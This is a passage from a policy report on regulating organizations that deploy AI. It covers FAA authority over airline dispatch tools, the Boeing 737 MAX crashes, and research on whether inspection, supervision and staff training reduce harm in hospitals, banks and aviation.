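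The U.S. Code's *§ 40113. Administrative* also lets the FAA take any action it "considers necessary" to carry out the law. This looks like a housekeeping power, so the agency should not rely on it alone. The FAA should also check any rule on dispatch software against the section on aircraft dispatching that Congress added to the statute in 2024. CMS lost the nursing home cases partly because it had replaced a standard that Congress had set.

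Cost is unlikely to be a major problem. The FAA estimated in 2015 that the entire safety management rule would cost airlines $224 million over ten years, not counting the cost of fixing the hazards they found. That is about $2.5 million for each of the 90 airlines covered. Adding an AI inventory and some training should cost much less.

The FAA would have a harder time proving that the added duties are worth their cost. For the 2015 rule, the agency identified 123 accidents over ten years with causes that a safety management system could have addressed. It still estimated the benefits at $205 million to $472 million, and the low end was less than the rule's cost. Congress had ordered that rule but has not ordered one on AI. Serious airline accidents are also rare, so the FAA would have few cases showing what a badly supervised dispatch tool does. It would probably have to rely on near misses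 and on tests like the hypothetical airline's.

The FAA could more easily issue guidance, such as an advisory circular explaining that an AI dispatch tool is a "new system" under Part 5 and describing a sound way to test it. The circular would mostly apply an existing duty. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May 27, bars guidance from adding legal requirements and requires a good-faith estimate of what companies will spend on following it. Congress has also told the FAA to consult affected companies, as appropriate, before it changes its guidance.

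### What the FAA and Europe are planning

The FAA's most visible AI project is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a traffic planning system that the agency runs itself. Aero Crew News' *FAA Launches AI Traffic Management System at Three DC-Area Airports* (2026) reported in September that the FAA had begun a soft launch at the Washington area's three main airports. The system analyzes airline schedules, among other data. ch-aviation's *US FAA to launch AI-driven platform to aid ATC issues* puts its cost at $875 million. According to Ryan's *Duffy* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised that AI will enter the airspace gradually and under human oversight.

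The FAA is considering more uses of AI within the agency. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reported that its administrator, Bryan Bedford, named spaceflight data, certification projects and weather prediction as possibilities. None of these uses would give airlines new duties.

The FAA operates SMART, which makes it a deployer, and it now faces questions much like those in the sample requirement. In October, Democrats on the House transportation committee sought a GAO review of how the agency had assessed the system's risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). In November, House Democrats asked about safety testing, staff training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

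The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed plans for the industry. Its guidance requires any AI that assists pilots to be transparent to the crew and remain under human command, and does not yet permit flight systems that keep learning while in use. In November 2025 EASA proposed technical standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, designed to fit the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The standards cover machine-learning tools that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of the industry. An American airline could use such standards to decide how to test a dispatch tool, since Part 5 does not specify a method.

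### An earlier assessment

In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) examined whether the FAA needs new powers over AI. They listed likely uses of AI in air traffic control and in aircraft, then matched each to the FAA offices and statutes that govern it. They concluded that the agency probably needed no new authority for either, but did need to update its rules and procedures, including those on software testing, pilot training, cybersecurity and data. They also found that the FAA seemed to lack the AI experts to do this.

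The CSET study did not focus on tools airlines use on the ground, such as dispatch software. The case for using existing powers is at least as strong for these tools, because Part 5 already covers new systems of any kind.

The Supreme Court decided Loper Bright at the end of June 2024, after the study, but the wording of section 44701 still gives the FAA a strong position. President Trump has revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Corrigan and colleagues had identified as a possible source of technical staff. They also said controllers might one day use AI forecasts of air traffic, and the FAA has since begun using an AI system, SMART, in planning traffic. Their concern that the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control is now more pressing, because the agency has to judge the safety of its own AI system.

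### Is aviation a good model for other sectors?

Supporters of the aviation approach can point to its small number of operators, shared safety data and long experience with automation. The small number of operators is hard to copy. The 2015 rule covered 90 airlines, compared with roughly 5,000 hospitals, so the FAA can know each airline well enough to write individual terms for it. Even so, several airlines and trade groups doubted that the agency could review 90 safety plans on time. The FAA also refused to accept private audits as proof of compliance with Part 5, while Medicare relies on private accreditors for most hospitals. If CMS also rejected private audits, it would need many more inspectors.

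Sharing data on incidents is easier to imitate. By 2015 about two-thirds of airlines had a program through which employees could report safety problems. Congress protects certain voluntary safety reports from public release by the FAA, though a passenger's lawyer may still be able to obtain them in a lawsuit. Hospitals could adopt similar programs, but they might learn less from one another than airlines that fly the same type of plane, which can expect it to behave in much the same way. The same sepsis model can need very different alert settings from one hospital to another.

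Aviation's experience with automation goes back to the first autopilot in 1912, and pilots now spend much of each flight monitoring automated systems. Corrigan and colleagues draw the lesson that automation reduces the number of problems but makes the remaining ones harder for people to diagnose, so training matters more. That lesson applies to a nurse with a sepsis alert as much as to a pilot. Aviation's experience is less helpful for testing AI, because automation in today's aircraft mostly follows fixed rules. The FAA's methods for approving software depend on the same input always giving the same result, which is difficult to guarantee with some AI systems.

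Airlines also have an advantage over most hospitals and banks that buy AI. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it, so the airline's own safety checks start with a product that a regulator has already examined. The hypothetical fuel tool had no such approval, and neither do many of the prediction tools built into hospital records. Design approval can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, and an airline may then have little chance of finding the flaw itself.

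## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of operator duties

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, with 157 on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused a control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI trained on data. But the airlines relied on it much as a hospital relies on software it did not write, and no airline could have fixed MCAS's main flaw.

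### How a false reading became a dive

The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and no longer holds the plane up. The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they would probably worsen the plane's handling at high angles. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. It also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official investigation of the first crash. The Lion Air flight went wrong in this order:

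1. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The plane had another sensor on the right, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.
2. The pilots were flying by hand and retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to operate. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
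3. The captain pulled back on the control column. In a 737 this normally stops the motor from tilting the stabilizer further, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active.
4. The captain pressed a switch to tilt the stabilizer back. This also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later because the sensor was still wrong.
5. Whenever a pilot undid only part of the movement, the remainder added to the next one. Two uncorrected activations were enough to push the stabilizer to its limit.

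MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the plane needed. The first officer corrected too little and was soon pulling with a force of 103 pounds. The regulations allow a design to require no more than 75 pounds.

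The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor. But the bad sensor had also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The pilots were still working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed when they lost control of the plane.

### Design and certification

Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, but it never simulated a false activation of that size. It rated a false activation as "major", the second mildest of four categories.

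That rating determined how reliable the sensors had to be. The rules allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million hours, though it based this on a single failure in a young fleet. By that estimate, one sensor met the limit for a "major" failure but not for a "hazardous" one. A higher rating would also have required Boeing to do a more rigorous analysis, which would probably have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

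Boeing chose the milder rating because it expected pilots to respond quickly. Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer could assume that pilots would need about one second to notice a problem and three more to act. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds, but did not move the stabilizer back until MCAS had been pushing it for ten seconds. Another crew, flying the same plane with the same fault the evening before, went through 12 activations in three minutes and 40 seconds before using the cutoff switches. Boeing had some warning, because one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and that no rule required it to.

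The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activations and faulty sensor data but did not pass those concerns on to the FAA. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit but did not update the formal safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. KNKT faulted both Boeing's documents and the FAA's oversight.

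### What pilots and airlines did not know

In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and out of the training table that lists differences between the MAX and older 737s. The FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not encounter it in normal flying, and that an existing checklist for a "runaway" stabilizer would cover any malfunction.

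According to KNKT, the last argument had two weaknesses. Pilots moving to the MAX did not practice that checklist again. The problem also looked different from the one in the checklist, because a runaway stabilizer moves continuously, while MCAS stopped whenever the pilots corrected it and then started again.

Lion Air's MAX also lacked a working alert for disagreement between its two sensors. Boeing had intended every MAX to have one, but a subcontractor's software enabled it only on planes with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. When Boeing found the mistake, it decided safety was not at risk and put off the fix until a later software update. With the alert, mechanics would have had a better chance of finding the bad sensor after the previous evening's flight.

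The House committee accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment", and there is strong evidence that Boeing concealed information from pilots and airlines. However, the FAA knew that MCAS existed and agreed to keep it out of the manual, so better disclosure to the regulator might not have been enough to inform the pilots.

### Lion Air's own failures

A Florida repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, and a mechanic in Bali installed it the day before the crash. The mechanic did not record the results of the required installation test, and the photographs offered as proof that the sensor had passed showed a different aircraft. When American investigators and Boeing repeated the test with a misaligned sensor, the test revealed the misalignment.

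The captain on the previous evening's flight reported the speed and altitude alerts, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutoff switches. Lion Air's duty manager thought the report described a routine fault. The safety department did not process it until the next working day, and by then the plane had taken off again. Under Indonesian rules, the previous evening's flight was a serious incident that required an official investigation.

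Lion Air had a safety management system, much like the one the FAA requires of US airlines. But its introductory course covered finding hazards and three other topics in a single hour, which KNKT thought was too little time. In December 2018, only about 5% of the airline's safety reports concerned hazards rather than events that had already happened. Better incident reporting could well have kept this plane on the ground, but it would not have changed MCAS on any other plane.

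KNKT listed nine contributing factors and did not rank them. Its report included 25 new recommendations to seven organizations, including Boeing, Lion Air and the FAA, according to an NTSB statement.

### The repair

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service. In November 2020 the FAA approved a new design and new pilot training, which included simulator sessions.

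Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Division V*, a document from Senator Cantwell's office, notes that the FAA had required safety management systems of airlines but not of manufacturers. The Act gave the agency 30 days to start writing a rule that would require them of companies holding both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate. These companies' systems must include confidential reporting by employees, as airlines' systems do. The FAA issued the rule in 2024, but the deadline for manufacturers falls more than six years after the Act.

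The Act also gives the FAA a larger role in approving the company employees who certify designs on its behalf, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The FAA must review its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and the FAA must ensure that flight manuals describe it.

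### What powers over airlines could have done alone

| Change | Could powers over airlines have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Yes. The FAA's emergency order was addressed to the planes' operators |
| Simulator training | Yes for US airlines, if the FAA had known what pilots needed to practice |
| Working sensor alert | Partly. An order to fit the optional display would have switched it on |
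| New MCAS software | No. The FAA can make airlines install a fix, but Boeing had to write it |
| Safety management at manufacturers | No |
| Closer control of delegated certification | No |

Grounding also put pressure on Boeing, which needed its customers to be able to fly the planes. A regulator with power only over airlines could therefore have forced some kind of redesign, but it would have had to rely on Boeing to explain the flaw and show that the new software worked.

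The sample requirement would have had limited effect if it had covered automation like MCAS. An airline could not have listed MCAS in its inventory, or trained pilots to handle it, without knowing that it existed. Local testing would almost certainly have missed the problem too. KNKT reports 25 false or early stall warnings, mostly from bad sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on all types of 737, or about one in every 9.6 million hours. An airline with 60 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would see one roughly every 53 years. Incident records would have been the most useful of the five duties, because the same plane had shown the fault the evening before it crashed.

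After the first crash, regulators tried to manage the danger through the airlines. They ordered operators to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unexpected stabilizer movement but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The MAX kept flying with the old software, and a second plane crashed less than five months after the first. This was a weak operator duty, so its failure doesn't prove that full simulator training would have failed too.

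US regulators could not have used their powers over airlines to require training at Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines, because Indonesia and Ethiopia supervised those airlines. Boeing's new software protects passengers on every MAX, whichever country supervises the airline.

### Could better training have saved the second plane?

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed to the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Ethiopia's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered the plane, even with MCAS pushing the nose down, if it had managed the situation properly under existing procedures. The French investigators' summary, BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ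 et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. According to Flightradar24, it is very unusual for the American and French agencies to publish separate comments on another country's report.

The American and French view has some support. The Lion Air crew that flew the evening before the crash saved its plane, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly never trained in the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the stabilizer motor for a time, as the new instructions required, but it was running again before the final dive. More practice might have prevented the crash, but better maintenance probably would not have, because the plane had no known faults before takeoff.

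Even very good training would leave a risk. If 5,000 planes with the old software each flew 3,000 hours a year, about 1.6 sensors would fail each year at the failure rate for all 737s. Half of those failures would affect the sensor that MCAS was using. If trained crews recovered nine times out of ten, one plane would still crash about every 13 years. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that manufacturers should first build aircraft without "inadvertent traps".

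### When the comparison with AI suppliers holds

An AI supplier is in a position like Boeing's if its customers can't inspect or change the product, and every copy has the same fault, which appears too rarely for any one customer to find. The danger is greatest when the system acts before a person can step in. A bank's AI agent that moves large sums by itself could meet all of these conditions. Training the bank's staff would help, but the supplier would have to repair the agent and tell its other customers.

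The comparison is weaker for a tool like Epic's sepsis model. It gives nurses a score and does not treat anyone, and a hospital can turn it off and carry on working. Its accuracy also varies between hospitals, so local testing can find problems that Epic might miss. But the first version used antibiotics as an input, which was more like MCAS because it affected every customer and only Epic could change it.

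Boeing could also reproduce the MCAS fault in a simulator and check that the new software prevented it. A supplier of generative AI may not be able to do this because the system's answers vary, so customers would need to keep watching for the fault after the repair.

The 2020 Act would be hard to copy for AI. Its safety management duty applies to companies that already need FAA certificates for their designs and factories. Most AI suppliers need no such certificate, so Congress would first have to decide which of them to regulate and which agency should do it.

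## Evidence on whether inspection, oversight and training reduce harm

An agency that adopted the sample requirement would have to give a court some evidence that the duties it imposes make patients, customers or passengers safer. Researchers have studied how outside inspections affect hospitals and banks, but little of that work concerns AI. Experiments testing whether people notice bad advice from a machine are more relevant but much smaller.

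### Accreditation and patient outcomes

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. The study used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions for 15 common illnesses and six types of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses and for hospital size and type, and in effect compared hospitals within the same region.

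| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The accredited hospitals' only clear advantage was a lower readmission rate among medical patients. The difference in deaths among medical patients was not statistically significant at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

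All these hospitals were inspected in some way, so the study can't show whether inspection is better than no inspection. The two groups were also very different. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and most were rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for this, but they expected any remaining bias to favor accreditation, because hospitals with more money are more likely to choose it. An AI standard would therefore not obviously protect patients better if accreditors applied it than if state inspectors did.

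The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini objected that accreditation isn't designed to improve every aspect of care, so researchers should measure what it is designed to improve. That is a fair point for AI, since better oversight of one sepsis model might barely change a hospital's overall death rate. Pellegrini (2019) also cited a count of 170 published studies, 79% of which favored accreditation or certification. The count is less persuasive because much of the older research measured whether hospitals followed recommended procedures, many of which the Joint Commission itself checks, and because journals tend to publish positive results.

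Studies of patients' health are more mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, covers 24 of them, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals became accredited, though treatment may have been improving anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compares trends over time and reports no gain in quality and a possible rise in hospital deaths. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but they doubt that this fully explains the results.

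### The week the inspectors arrive

Michael Barnett and colleagues studied the effect of the inspection visit itself. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months, so patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted just before or after. The study compared about 245,000 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks at 1,984 hospitals with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, from 2008 to 2012.

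Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The plausible range was 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the benefit faded soon after the inspectors left. Hospital infections and most other safety measures stayed the same, so the benefit did not come from the things inspectors look for. The researchers' best guess was that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching.

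If so, a visit every two or three years will not keep nurses alert to a sepsis model's mistakes. The hospital would need its own people to keep checking between visits, which is roughly the purpose of the sample requirement's officer and incident records. Barnett's study can't show whether an internal officer has the same effect on staff as an outside inspector, and staff would probably get used to someone they see every day.

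### Closer supervision of banks

Bank supervision is harder to study because examiners spend most of their time at big or troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve divides supervision of the companies that own banks among 12 districts, whose borders have hardly changed since 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $26 billion company would therefore be the top priority in St. Louis but a minor one in New York.

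Federal Reserve time sheets from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. The largest companies in each district, usually the top five, received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers matched them with similar companies that ranked lower in other districts.

The closely watched companies had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and steadier earnings. The difference was greatest in downturns. They were no less profitable and didn't grow noticeably more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20% more supervisory time is associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

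This evidence is stronger than that from the hospital studies, but the researchers could not fully rule out that a region's leading bank is safer for some other reason, such as weaker competition. They also couldn't tell what the examiners did with the extra hours. They suggest that supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over their colleagues. The study neither supports nor refutes the OCC and FDIC's complaint about paperwork, because its time sheets don't separate hours spent on loans from hours spent on procedures.

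Later research found that strict supervision has drawbacks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that during the 2008 financial crisis, stricter supervisors made banks admit losses and closed failing ones sooner. This saved the FDIC money but could also reduce lending. In Brazil, the central bank uses software to flag suspicious figures in banks' reports. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that after being flagged, banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reporting and cut lending to weaker firms, some of which may have deserved the loans.

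The closest parallel to AI oversight is the European Central Bank's (ECB) 2024 test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack, which it first announced in March 2023. All 109 of the largest euro area banking groups answered a 395-item questionnaire about their technology, management and emergency plans. At 28 of them, supervisors also checked the answers on site and made the bank restore critical systems from backups. The ECB did not publish individual banks' results or automatically penalize poor ones, but it used the findings in its yearly review of each bank.

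Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, found that average spending on cybersecurity rose by about 45% after the announcement. They used earlier data to predict what each bank should spend, and labeled the half that fell furthest below the prediction as laggards. Spending at the laggards rose by 81% relative to the others. The increase came from laggards that then faced intensive follow-up from supervisors, while spending did not change significantly at those that got little attention.

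The 45% figure is a before-and-after comparison, so part of it may reflect a general rise in concern about hackers. The contrast among the lagging banks is more informative, though supervisors may have followed up most with banks that were already making changes. The study also measures spending on security, which does not necessarily reduce breaches, just as buying a course on AI does not necessarily help a hospital catch more errors.

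Still, the result suggests that an agency can change behavior without fines if it checks the answers. A questionnaire asking banks whether they keep an AI inventory would probably do little by itself. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Palligkinis, Jo and Demartis, 2026) similarly found that European banks set aside more money against bad property loans after on-site inspections and kept doing so, while the effect of narrower, targeted reviews soon wore off. Bank examiners can return to see whether a bank corrected a problem, which may be why the effect of on-site inspections lasted when the effect in hospitals did not.

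A 2025 review for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, covered 212 publications. It is still not known how much each part of supervision contributes, according to *BCBS published a literature review on supervisory effectiveness*, a note by a contributor to the review.

### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

Inspection can make an organization assign people to watch its AI, but those people also have to notice when it is wrong. Because of automation bias, they may follow a bad recommendation or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, a nurse could easily overlook sepsis during a patient's first hour because there is no alert, even though Epic's model does not yet have a reliable score.

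In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI still follow a chatbot's incorrect advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other half received unaltered recommendations.

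Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 21. The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by around 28 points per affected case. The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot and knew that it could be wrong.

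The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, and its error rate of one in two is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Current chatbots are also much better than ChatGPT-4o, but their remaining errors may be no easier to catch, because people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. The 20 hours of training did not solve the problem, but the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every doctor in it had taken the course.

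AI can also improve doctors' performance, so the earlier trial does not show that the doctors should have worked without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomized trial from 2025, tested 60 AI-trained doctors. Those given a chatbot scored about 71%, and those left with conventional references scored about 43%. A tool can raise the average a great deal and still lead trained people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Regulators who rely on human oversight are counting on people to catch those mistakes.

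### Loss of skill

People may also get worse at a task they usually leave to a machine. This matters when the machine is down, and it can weaken oversight, because someone who can no longer do the work has little basis for judging the machine's answer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more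 than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterward they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service.

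There are reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. If the whole drop were lost skill, doctors would be missing adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI, and some of those growths would become cancer.

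Three months is also a very short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures to lose a skill. The doctors may have been concentrating less because they had come to expect the AI's help, which would be easier to reverse. An editorial on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes "a reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from working with this kind of tool. For now, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor staff who use AI, but a hospital can't use it to predict how much skill they might lose.

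Training staff before launch would do little about this risk, because the loss of skill comes later. Hospitals could instead have staff do some of the work without the tool and compare the results over time, as the Polish clinics in effect did.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

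Green argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and may add their own bias when they do either. Green also argues that these policies let governments adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will check it. If the check doesn't work, the public is left with the tool's errors and a false sense of security. Blame also tends to fall on the official using the tool instead of on the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

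A hospital could use the sample requirement to shift blame to its nurses. If its sepsis model misses most cases but every nurse has passed a course on the model's limits, the hospital can respond to a patient's death by showing the training record and saying that the nurse should have known better. A certificate such as the Joint Commission's, which asks for both training and monitoring, could make the hospital's position look stronger.

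Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the tool suits the decision and to present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review that case. Local testing fits this proposal well. Most of the policies Green criticizes concern government decisions about people, such as whom to jail or investigate. Some of those decisions may be unsuitable for an algorithm however accurate it is, an objection few people would raise to a sepsis score.

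Those who still favor human oversight can reply that it fails mostly under bad conditions, which a regulator can change. They would put less weight on training than on whether the overseer has enough time, a screen that shows what is needed to check the answer, and the authority to stop the tool.

Time is the easiest of these to quantify. During its silent test, Mass General Brigham's sepsis model raised roughly 240 flags a day across the group's hospitals, and about 27 were correct. If a nurse took ten minutes to check each flag properly, the hospitals would need 40 hours of nursing time a day for this one tool. If they provided only eight hours, a nurse would have two minutes for each flag, and no training course would make up for the lost time. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation in 2010 and found that people monitor machines worst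 when they have several tasks at once. This affected experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably fixed it.

Designers can also change what the overseer sees. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with a chatbot's help. Some of them also saw how accurate the chatbot usually was and a color-coded signal of how much confidence to place in each answer. A weakness of this kind of signal is that a confident but wrong answer may get the color for high confidence and make the doctor less careful.

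Authority matters because a person who notices a fault may not be able to act on it. The OCC's framework accounts for this for employees who monitor a bank's AI agent. A nurse who notices that the sepsis model is failing can ignore its alerts for one patient, but usually can't switch it off for the whole hospital.

The reply explains convincingly why oversight fails, but it is less certain that better conditions would fix the problem. Doctors in the chatbot trial had more than 12 minutes for each case and were completely free to reject the advice, yet they still missed errors. None of these experiments directly compared training with a lighter workload or the power to stop a tool, so the claim that workload and the power to stop a tool matter more than training is plausible but unproven.

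### What this means for the five duties

Local testing has the best support, since Michigan researchers used it to show that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. Their study did not measure whether patients do better at hospitals that test this way.

Testing could also cover the people who use the tool. A hospital could plant a few known errors in a training version of the software, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many the staff catch. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If nurses caught only three errors in ten, the hospital could try a different screen or a lighter workload, then repeat the test. This would answer part of Green's objection, because the hospital would have evidence about its own oversight instead of an assumption.

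The evidence that incident records reduce harm consists more of examples than of measured effects. As the Lion Air crash showed, records can prevent harm only if someone reads them in time and can ground the plane or, with AI, switch off the model. A regulator would do more good by setting a deadline for reviewing serious incidents than by requiring a longer report form.

None of the studies here tested a named officer or an inventory separately. The nearest support for an officer comes from Hirtle and colleagues, who suggest that supervision may work by strengthening a bank's risk managers but did not test this. The argument for an inventory is mostly common sense, since a hospital can't test or withdraw a tool it doesn't know it has. Both duties are cheap, so an agency could probably defend them with modest evidence, but it shouldn't promise that they will save lives.

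Staff training has the firmest legal basis of these duties in health care, but the evidence that it reduces harm is among the weakest. The chatbot trial suggests that even a fairly long course leaves people open to automation bias, and no experiment described here compared trained staff with untrained staff. Training is still worth requiring, because a nurse can't allow for the model's blind first hour without knowing about it. But an agency that relied mainly on training because courts are likely to accept it would be passing over duties that are more likely to work.

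## Rules for deployers and rules for developers compared

Local testing has better evidence behind it than staff training, but it is also easier to challenge in court. How much that matters varies by sector, because each regulator relies on different legal authority and has different ways to punish a violation. The main powers over deployers compare as follows, assuming that each regulator uses the proper procedure and covers only the AI tools it has authority over:

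| Power | Legal basis | Legal risk | Duties it supports | Sanction | Direction of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
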